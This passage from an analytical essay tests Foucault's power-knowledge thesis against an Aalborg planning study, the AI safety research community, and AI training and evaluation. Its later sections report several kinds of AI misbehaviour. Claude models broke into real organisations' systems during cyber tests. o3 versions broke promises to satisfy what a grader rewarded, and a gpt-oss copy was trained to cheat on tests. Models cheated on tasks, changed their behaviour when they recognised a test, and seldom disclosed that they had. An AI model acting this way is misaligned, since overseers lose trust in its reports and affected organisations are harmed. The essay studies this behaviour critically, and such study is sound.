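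Much of what happened in Aalborg also fits the tool explanation. The political scientist Rune Premfors (1999) writes in his review that key actors often used expert knowledge "as an instrument of power", a view Bacon could have accepted. There is less evidence that power shaped the planners' own categories or what they could measure. They counted cars, buses and shoppers much as planners in other cities did, and got figures that the Chamber disliked.

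Laitin makes a more serious criticism. In a later book, Flyvbjerg summarised the study and concluded that the interpretation with the stronger power base became "Aalborg's truth". Laitin thinks this is close to a tautology, because we know how strong the Chamber was only from the fact that its view won. For a real explanation, he would want to know which resources helped the Chamber most and how it used them, for example through bribes, campaign contributions or threats to move businesses elsewhere. He would also want to know how far it moved people from what they originally wanted, and what its weaker opponents thought would happen if they defied it.

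The charge of tautology goes too far. The book contains evidence of the Chamber's strength that does not depend on who won. The politician in charge of the city's technical department always came from a party close to business and often settled important matters directly with the Chamber. The police, who were the Chamber's allies, declined to enforce key parts of the plan. But Laitin is right about the missing mechanisms. Gasper, a more sympathetic reader, also notices that Flyvbjerg "delicately refrains" from investigating everything the Chamber did to get its way. In *A Perestroikan Straw Man Answers Back* (2004), Flyvbjerg replied that Laitin had grossly misrepresented the later book.

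Some of Flyvbjerg's general statements would also fit any outcome. Gasper complains of the "literary vagueness" of "the context of rationality is power", which Flyvbjerg likes to repeat. If the council had carried out its plan in full, Flyvbjerg could have said that this showed the council's power. In defence of case studies, Flyvbjerg says that they usually force researchers to give up ideas they started with. He says he abandoned the textbook picture of free markets when he found businessmen in Aalborg making illicit deals to block competition. That is a good reason to trust his eye for detail. But the theory he gave up came from economists, and he doesn't say what he could have found in Aalborg that would have made him give up Nietzsche's or Foucault's.

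Gasper says that the Danish edition of Flyvbjerg's study helped bring about a new approach to planning in Aalborg in the 1990s, in which citizens' groups took part earlier and more fully. The book had presented evidence that Aalborg had done worse than many cities whose plans had won no prizes. Flyvbjerg was a university researcher with no authority over the shopkeepers and officials he studied, yet his findings about them helped change who had a say in planning their city.

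## Evidence from AI risk expertise

Like Flyvbjerg, most people who study the dangers of AI have no authority over the companies they write about. Some have still influenced laws, and AI companies let a few read confidential records. Their field is only about 25 years old, so we can often tell whether the knowledge or the authority came first.

### The Princeton study

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton made the first detailed study of people working on AI safety as a community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, whose members were interested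 in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available), longtermism (which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future), and the risk of human extinction.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explains how the work began. In 2022 the group started with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to the field. The group then analysed four ways the community grew and produced knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, announced this research together with a companion project that looked at how alignment specialists do their work.

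The community grew online, through career advice and web forums. The careers website 80,000 Hours listed jobs that it said could help prevent an AI catastrophe, and forum members quickly built on one another's research without waiting for peer review. Forecasters estimated dates and probabilities for unprecedented events. Research papers gave newcomers problems to work on, and prize competitions paid people to solve problems that the organisers had chosen. Each of these activities can produce knowledge and influence people at the same time. A prize for the best essay on how an AI system might deceive its developers would attract new ideas, but students would also learn from it which questions funders think are important.

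Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe only one community, so they can't show that it is unusual. Physicists also have job boards, unreviewed papers and prizes. Ahmed partly accepts this. She told Overthink that the community's foundations, think tanks and polling organisations work as such institutions were designed to. The study also started with one fund, which may have made the field look more united than it was. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses the study to explain a culture that it says drives much of today's research and policymaking, but Ahmed's group did not measure the culture's effect on policy.

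The field has kept growing since 2022, even though the Future Fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. 80,000 Hours had recommended AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, but Ahmed already pointed out in the interview that this was no longer true.

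### Who counts as an expert

Someone who builds AI systems is not necessarily an expert on their dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

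Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. For 63% of respondents, the term was either completely new or no more than a name. The figure was 58% for *scalable oversight*, which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, and 33% for the alignment problem itself. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

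People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Respondents also read one of four short texts (three warnings about technology and one ordinary magazine article about AI), and hardly anyone's opinions changed much. This doesn't rule out Field's explanation, since a few minutes' reading can't replace years of study, but it is at least as likely that people who already worry about AI go and read about it.

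Field measured knowledge of AI safety by familiarity with the community's own terms. The least familiar was *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI systems should do what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. An engineer who has spent ten years finding out why face recognition software leads the police to arrest the wrong people might never have come across the phrase, and would get a low score. Knowing the vocabulary also doesn't make someone right. The people who know more of the terms may be right, as immunologists are when they disagree with parents who refuse vaccines, or wrong, as astrologers are when they disagree with astronomers.

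The survey provides even less evidence about the safety researchers' own opinions. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and each of their average scores is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave scores. However, concern about AI extended well beyond this group. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

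It isn't obvious why the expert on face recognition should be outside the field of AI safety. On the simplest definition, AI safety research is any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk in ways that don't fit this definition. People who study present harms such as bias usually call their subject AI ethics.

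In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

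Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, and concluded that the link depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few prolific authors connect the whole network. The gap between the fields is real, but smaller than the 58% suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of authors from the two fields were connected, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

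AI risk expertise partly passes the category test. The community's forums, fellowships and conferences helped create the category of "AI safety researcher" and decide who belongs in it, but they did not create the harms. For example, a man whom the police arrest because of a software error is harmed whether or not anyone discusses his case at a conference.

A proper variation test needs two groups that work in different institutions on the same problem. The split between the two fields doesn't meet this standard, because their researchers study different dangers, and people who study different problems seldom write papers together anyway, as with cardiologists and dentists. Roytburg and Miller mention a more promising pair, ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability. Both groups try to explain what goes on inside opaque models. However,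 Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors and did not compare the groups' conclusions, so the test lacks data.

Their figures count against a stronger claim by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, the editors of the First Monday issue. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes them as saying that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science can publish. Yet nearly 3,000 ethics papers were published. Burrell and Metcalf could correctly answer that a paper on fairness need not criticise anyone's power, but testing their claim would then require counting the papers that do.

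### Who pays

AI safety depends on few donors. *Closing the Gap*, a Substack essay, estimates that the field received roughly $110–130 million in outside funding in 2024, about 60% of it from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The essay's dollar figure for the foundation, $50–63 million, implies a lower share, between 38% and 57%, but even 38% is a lot for one donor. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups, including universities, that work on the arrival of very powerful AI.

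These grants apparently do not include what AI companies pay their own safety researchers. Much of the work has moved from universities to the companies and to non-profits. According to Transformer, the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Many people in the field already believed its conclusions when there was hardly any money in it, which is a reason to doubt the natural suspicion that donors bought those conclusions. The end of the Future Fund is weaker evidence. The community kept its beliefs when that money stopped, but other donors with similar beliefs were still paying. Transformer also published a long criticism of Coefficient Giving's influence, even though the foundation is its main funder.

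Funders probably have more effect on which questions researchers ask. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a chapter on these donors, describes their efforts as unusually focused on technical issues at the expense of social ones. Transformer gives the example of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the surge of interest in it reflects the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, said it was popular because students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

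Foucault had this sort of influence in mind when he wrote about the "forms and possible domains" of knowledge, and such influence does not make the findings false.

Companies can also stop research from being published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there formed an "enormous apparatus" for reviewing papers, and that most of the reviewers' comments were about how a paper would look. The employee also said that researchers who expected trouble avoided some projects. This is one anonymous person's account, but if it is accurate, the company affected what its staff tried to find out as well as what they published.

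### Who decides what outsiders see

Outsiders can't learn how a company monitors its unreleased models unless the company shows them its records. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, has had such access several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of its report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

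In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public report could not have found out for themselves.

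Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments changed none of their conclusions. Still, the right to veto reverses the relationship in Foucault's examination, where a patient at the Hôtel-Dieu could not veto the doctor's notes.

METR had much closer access for its next assessment, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure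 nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR could publish that conclusion, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that would help other developers go faster. That is a sensible aim, because a method that speeds up research would be valuable to competitors and might make AI more dangerous in their hands too. But only people who have seen the redacted passages can judge whether that reason explains every redaction. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had been made.

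The difference between public and private knowledge was sometimes small. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but readers would have learned more from "about two".

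Anthropic also sets the threshold that its models are not supposed to cross unnoticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the recent changes to its safety policy. There may have been good reasons for the update, but the company that built the models also decided which of them would count as a warning.

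AI risk expertise passes the access test, since METR learned things that an equally competent outsider could not have learned. But the authority belonged to Anthropic, which owned the records and gave METR permission to be there.

Giving outsiders access to records can also produce knowledge before they read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of its models' actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling material to share with METR, staff discovered a set of records that the search had missed and that contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

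The consequence test gives a more mixed result. If the reviewers had judged the risk to be high in October, Anthropic could have stopped them from saying so, and METR could not have made it withdraw a model. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This could embarrass Anthropic, but Anthropic did not have to act on it. Claims about risk have had firmer consequences when legislators acted on them, as in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that Anthropic supported.

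Outside reviewers may soon matter more. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, and their effect will depend on who chooses the auditors, what the auditors can demand to see and whether a company can veto what they write. An auditor who needs the company's permission to publish would be in much the same position as METR in October. If only some auditors need permission, researchers will be able to compare their reports with the others', which would supply some of the data that the variation test lacks.

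### A growing danger

AI systems have become more capable of causing harm, which alone might explain why research on the danger has grown and why the people who study it have gained authority. In the interview, Ahmed called many of the community's fears speculative. She doubted that chatbots would help people make biological weapons, since the instructions were already online and the hard part was getting a laboratory and materials. In a reply to critics quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has since seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with such weapons, and has blocked possible attempts to misuse the models.

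There is more public evidence about computer break-ins. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the intended limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off, so the figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. But a break-in by Claude is a problem for an organisation whether or not anyone there knows the concept of instrumental convergence.

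These incidents make it hard to believe that donors or forum moderators invented the danger. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to want its models to stay out of other people's computers. A common cause therefore explains much of the field's recent growth and probably most of the new attention from governments.

The power-knowledge thesis explains the field's beginnings less well. Transformer traces modern alignment research to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI system that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else to do so. No system at the time could have done this. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe".

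The early researchers also had very little authority, so under the failure test their work is a case against *no knowledge without power*. They developed concepts, arguments and a list of problems long before companies or governments listened to them. A defender of the thesis can point out that Yudkowsky's institute had donors and that forum moderators decided whose posts people saw. This is power under Foucault's broad definition, but it is no more power than the referees of a mathematics journal have. The defender can also say that the early work was not yet savoir because hardly anyone counted it as knowledge, but this is open to the complaint in Allen's abstract that such a definition guarantees a link with power.

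We have to look at who owned the records to explain why METR saw some that university researchers could not, and at who offered the grants to explain why so many students chose mechanistic interpretability over other ways of making models safer. A growing danger does not explain these facts either.

### Open argument and costly warnings

People in the field argue in public, which is a good answer to the charge that they only listen to one another. Transformer, despite its criticism, says that the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. Posting on a forum is also faster than publishing a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish one, which is a very long time in AI.

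Nathan Calvin listed nine Anthropic decisions that he thought hard to reconcile with the company's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new safety policy that dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei answered his critics by citing decisions that had cost the company a lot of money, such as filtering biological questions very aggressively, delaying the Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees about the costs, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions.

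A company's warning is better evidence of sincerity if it loses the company customers. Transformer points out that companies can use talk of catastrophe as advertising, by claiming that a technology this dangerous needs responsible people like themselves to build it first. A refused sale is harder to see as advertising. But sincere people can be wrong, and a company that gives up some revenue for safety might still not give up enough.

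Outside critics have also made Anthropic correct itself. The company wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, rather than as evidence that the model had bad goals. It later corrected the letter. Anthropic had an early chance to tell legislators what the incidents meant, but that did not make its interpretation true.

Critics who find the field insular reply that open argument among friends is a weak check. Transformer notes that people get into the Alignment Forum by winning the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from organisations linked to effective altruism. Krueger reports that safety researchers outside universities often told him they did not publish in mainstream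 venues because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

Transformer also quotes researchers who compare the study of *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language 50 years ago. They warn that both fields attract people who badly want to see a certain kind of behaviour and may therefore read too much into what they observe. The researchers want better experiments, but they do not conclude that scheming is imaginary.

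The best numbers on this point come from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which examined only ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central result. With so small a sample, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also coded the papers alone and was proposing rules to fix the problem. Even so, the result fits the critics' description of a field whose members are candid about their doubts but seldom have outsiders check their work.

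The chapter on donors notes that some dangers of AI may appear only in the future, so the people working on them get little useful feedback, whereas a ship's pilot who doesn't know the rocks will soon hit one. This matters for the idea that people defer to AI risk experts simply because they are competent. In the 2024 interview, Ahmed wondered what those who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up. That period ends between 2027 and 2029. If they are wrong, whether they keep their authority will help show how much of it came from competence.

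## Evidence from the training and testing of AI models

Developers can grade an AI model's answers within seconds and use the grades to change the model. Alignment researchers rely on these grades to train models and to learn how they behave. This grading looks a lot like Foucault's examination, with its cycle of watching, judging, recording and setting new norms.

### From graded answers to a system card

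Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. A model at this stage may respond to a question by adding three more questions, since lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers then teach it to give good answers, usually in something like these steps:

1. People write good answers to sample questions, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
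2. The model produces two or more answers to a new question. *Annotators*, people whom the developer pays to judge answers, pick the best one by following written guidelines.
3. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers annotators will prefer.
4. The first model answers many more questions, and the reward model scores every answer. Software then adjusts the first model's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

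The last step is a form of *reinforcement learning*. Suppose someone asks what to do about his father's chest pain, and one answer lists six possible causes while another tells him to call an ambulance. If annotators keep preferring the second kind of answer, the model will start telling people to call an ambulance, even in conversations no annotator sees.

Developers can replace the reward model with other automatic graders, such as a program that checks whether code works. In *constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic introduced, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and an AI model makes many of the judgments that annotators would otherwise make.

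Developers also test a model before releasing it and publish the results in a "system card". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model in CB-1, the class for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not in CB-2, which concerns new weapons. One reason was that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two of its other models.

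| Step of the examination | What matches | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Testers can read what a model writes | They can repeat a test thousands of times from an identical starting point |
| Judging against a norm | Annotators and automatic graders apply set standards | In training, the score leads directly to a change in the model |
| Recording | A system card lists results and compares them with earlier models' | One file covers every copy of the model |
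| Setting new norms | One model's weaknesses become a standard for judging the next | The developer that sets the norm also made the thing it examines, and can replace it |

The greatest difference is what follows the judgment. A schoolboy sent to the bench of the "ignorant" could study harder, sulk, or learn the answers by heart. A model in training has no chance to respond between the grade and the correction, because the software itself changes the numbers that produce the model's answers.

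AI researchers can also start again from an identical copy of a model. This lets them come close to running the same test twice on the same model, changing only the information it is given about what the examiner values. Historians of the examination have no such comparison, because no teacher could give one boy the same test twice, first believing that the inspector cares about spelling and then believing that he doesn't.

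### Pastoral power in a prompt

Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist in Kyoto, has tested Foucault's ideas in experiments with AI models. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) argues that alignment harms the models it is meant to make safe. (*Iatrogenesis* is harm caused by a treatment.) The argument depends on Foucault's idea of *pastoral power*, the power of a priest who guides people individually for their own good, learns their thoughts through confession and expects obedience. In Fukui's view, a model that checks its own answers against a list of principles is making a kind of confession, and ends up obeying as a matter of character.

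The experiments consisted of 262 simulated conversations. In 141 of them, four AI agents lived together for seven imaginary days in a research institute and discussed increasingly uncomfortable subjects. On each turn, an agent could speak to everyone, whisper to one other agent or write a private monologue. In some conversations, the software blocked one agent's remarks about sex and told the whole group, while in others it blocked them secretly. Fukui measured the effect with a "Collective Pathology Index", which goes up when agents write more monologues and use more sexual words, and down when they use more protective words.

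The index was higher under secret censorship than under open censorship in seven of the eight combinations of model and language. If secrecy made no difference and the eight combinations were independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 3.5% of the time. But the combinations weren't independent, because the four models took part in the same conversations. Fukui also compared secret censorship with no censorship. After correction for eight comparisons, only the difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Japanese was statistically significant. In Japanese, GPT-4o and Grok-2 scored higher without censorship than under secret censorship. The uncensored groups also contained four copies of one model instead of four different models, which may explain some of the differences.

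We would learn little about pastoral power even from a firm result. A priest guides people and gets to know them, whereas software that deletes messages does neither. If one member of a group keeps falling silent for no apparent reason, the others have something to puzzle over, and we would expect much the same from four people on a faulty telephone line.

The other 121 conversations come closer to Foucault's idea. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with no instructions, with Meta's standard safety instructions, or with those plus six ethical principles and an order to check every output against them. The pathology index hardly changed between these conditions. After seeing the data, Fukui devised a "Dissociation Index", which rises with monologues and protective words and falls with sexual words. Its average was below zero with no instructions and above zero with the longest instructions, in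 both languages and with or without secret censorship. Fukui takes this to show outward compliance and inner conflict.

But a model that simply followed the longest instructions would probably reflect more, use more protective words and say less about sex, so it would also get a high score. The monologues are better evidence. In a small early sample, 67% of those written under the longest instructions and secret censorship expressed conflict with what the agent had just said in public. None did in the English conversations without instructions. One person classified them, with a check on 40 examples, and Fukui agrees that someone needs to repeat the study. The experiment also varied only the instructions, so it did not test the effects of constitutional AI, which changes a model during training.

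### Sixteen languages

A second paper from the same month has the same main title but uses a different idea of Foucault's, the *security apparatus*. This kind of power tries to keep a whole population's figures within acceptable limits rather than forbid particular acts, as health officials do when they reduce the death rate from smallpox. Fukui (2026) argues that alignment works similarly, by reducing the harm that developers measure and moving the rest to where they don't look.

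The second paper reports 1,584 simulations in which ten agents lived in a residential home where the person in charge became increasingly coercive over fifteen rounds. Some, all or none of the agents received an instruction in English to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. In the first 150 simulations, which used Llama, giving every agent this instruction lowered the pathology index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire".

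A plausible explanation is that about 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. An appeal like "Let's all support each other" does little for someone the group is bullying. But the Japanese share was just as high when no agent had the instruction, so the instruction didn't cause the high share.

The backfire result is fragile. The paper's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, meaning that the researcher publicly recorded the hypotheses before collecting the data to test them, but Fukui later explains that the first study, which found the reversal, was exploratory. GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next did not show the reversal in Japanese, but the instruction may not have worked as intended in those models, because it did not increase protective language as much as Fukui had required. The instruction was also always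 in English, so agents talking in Japanese had to follow an instruction in a different language, which Fukui accepts as a possible explanation.

A further 1,174 simulations covered sixteen languages. Giving every agent the instruction raised the pathology index in eight languages, including Dutch, Italian and Korean, and lowered it in the other eight. Across the first eight, the instruction had no statistically significant effect overall, so it mostly failed to help rather than doing harm. The two groups of languages differed reliably only in how much private monologue the agents wrote, which the software identified as text in brackets or between asterisks.

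Fukui's main evidence for the security apparatus is that the dissociation index rose in fifteen of the sixteen languages (German was the exception), including most of those where the pathology index fell. Alignment therefore seems to produce a visible improvement at a hidden cost. However, the formulas almost guarantee this result:

- Pathology = monologue + sexual words − protective words
- Dissociation = monologue − sexual words + protective words

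Suppose an instruction works perfectly, so that agents use one standard deviation fewer sexual words, one standard deviation more protective words, and the same amount of monologue. Pathology then falls by 2 and dissociation rises by 2, although nothing has gone wrong. In English, pathology fell by 2.49 and dissociation rose by 1.40. Since the two indices add up to twice the monologue score, agents in English seem to have written less private monologue with the instruction, by about half a standard deviation. In that case, the rise in dissociation is not a hidden harm but the result of the same changes in word use that lowered pathology, counted with the opposite sign.

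The concept of the security apparatus also seems compatible with any outcome. GPT-4o-mini wrote almost no monologue, so the dissociation index could not be used for it. Fukui suggests that this model had closed the channel that would have made its inner tension visible. If conflict in the monologues is evidence of dissociation, and a lack of monologues is evidence of better-hidden dissociation, no model could count against the theory.

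The simulations give developers a good reason to test models in more than one language. But someone who had never read Foucault could have run them and drawn the same lesson, so they do little to support his theory.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Researchers who do not use Foucault provide better evidence that grading can change what a grade means. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether reinforcement learning makes a model do what its grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. Usually nobody can tell, because the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

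Højmark and colleagues separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leaders value by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If each copy does what its documents implied the grader rewards, its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. The researchers trained the copies on documents instead of putting the information in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

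They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The documents about finishing tasks therefore didn't teach it to break promises, but the documents about an honest grader mostly stopped it. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training across fourteen sets of coding tests, though the amount varied between tests. The researchers then studied gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. In a copy trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader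 was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the ordinary model.

The versions of o3 had no safety training, so these figures do not show how often the models people use side with a grader. They do show one way Foucault's cycle can go wrong. More control gave hospital doctors better observations, but more training by grades made the grades less informative, because a model could score well by following the grader rather than its developers. The same problem arises with a schoolboy who recites the catechism without believing it, but researchers can make two copies of a model and see what each one does.

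The result also partly resembles Hacking's looping effect. The patients with multiple personalities learned what their therapists expected, and these models changed their behaviour after learning what a grader expected. However, the patients were responding to a classification of themselves, while the models were responding to a description of the grader.

### Tests that look like tests

A model can also behave differently because it has recognised a test. AI researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, a term that need not imply consciousness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that partly reveal a model's internal workings and had a judge score each transcript from its behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked signs that the model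 was treating the situation as a test to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

These were all tests, so the model was right to suspect them, and the 43% does not measure how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. cheema also complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the suspicion made the model behave.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was one task in a couple of days'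 work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, British government testers found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

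*Discipline and Punish* describes a famous design for avoiding this difficulty. In the Panopticon, a prison planned by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not see whether he was there, so they would always have to behave as if he were watching. Anthropic asks for something similar when it encourages Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If peralice's result holds up, Fable 5.2 was more like a prisoner who can see into the tower, and its good behaviour under observation would be a poor guide to what it does at other times.

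### Can a model be subject to power?

There is a more basic objection to using any of these experiments as evidence for Foucault's thesis. Power in his 1982 sense works only over free subjects, who could act otherwise, and an AI model may not be a free subject. If it isn't, a developer who trains it is changing an object, which in Foucault's terms is exercising a capacity rather than power, as Pasteur did when he manipulated his microbes.

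Prompts are a harder case because an instruction to check every answer against six principles leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged, and the same model can respond to the same prompt in different ways. But varied responses alone don't make the model a free subject, since a die can land in six ways and nobody governs it. A free subject can also take account of what other people want and do something else. The o3 experiment is the best evidence that models have part of this ability, because the later version's behavior depended on what it had learned about the grader. Yet a chess program also responds to its opponent's moves, and we would not normally say that the opponent has power over it.

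Fukui concedes that the simulated agents have no motives in the human sense, and says the comparison with people concerns only the structure of the situation. But a power relation also needs a free subject. Fukui also argues that a model trained by constitutional AI cannot resist, because any objection it made would break the principles it had absorbed. If that were true, there would be no power relation by Foucault's definition, just as there is none with the slave in chains.

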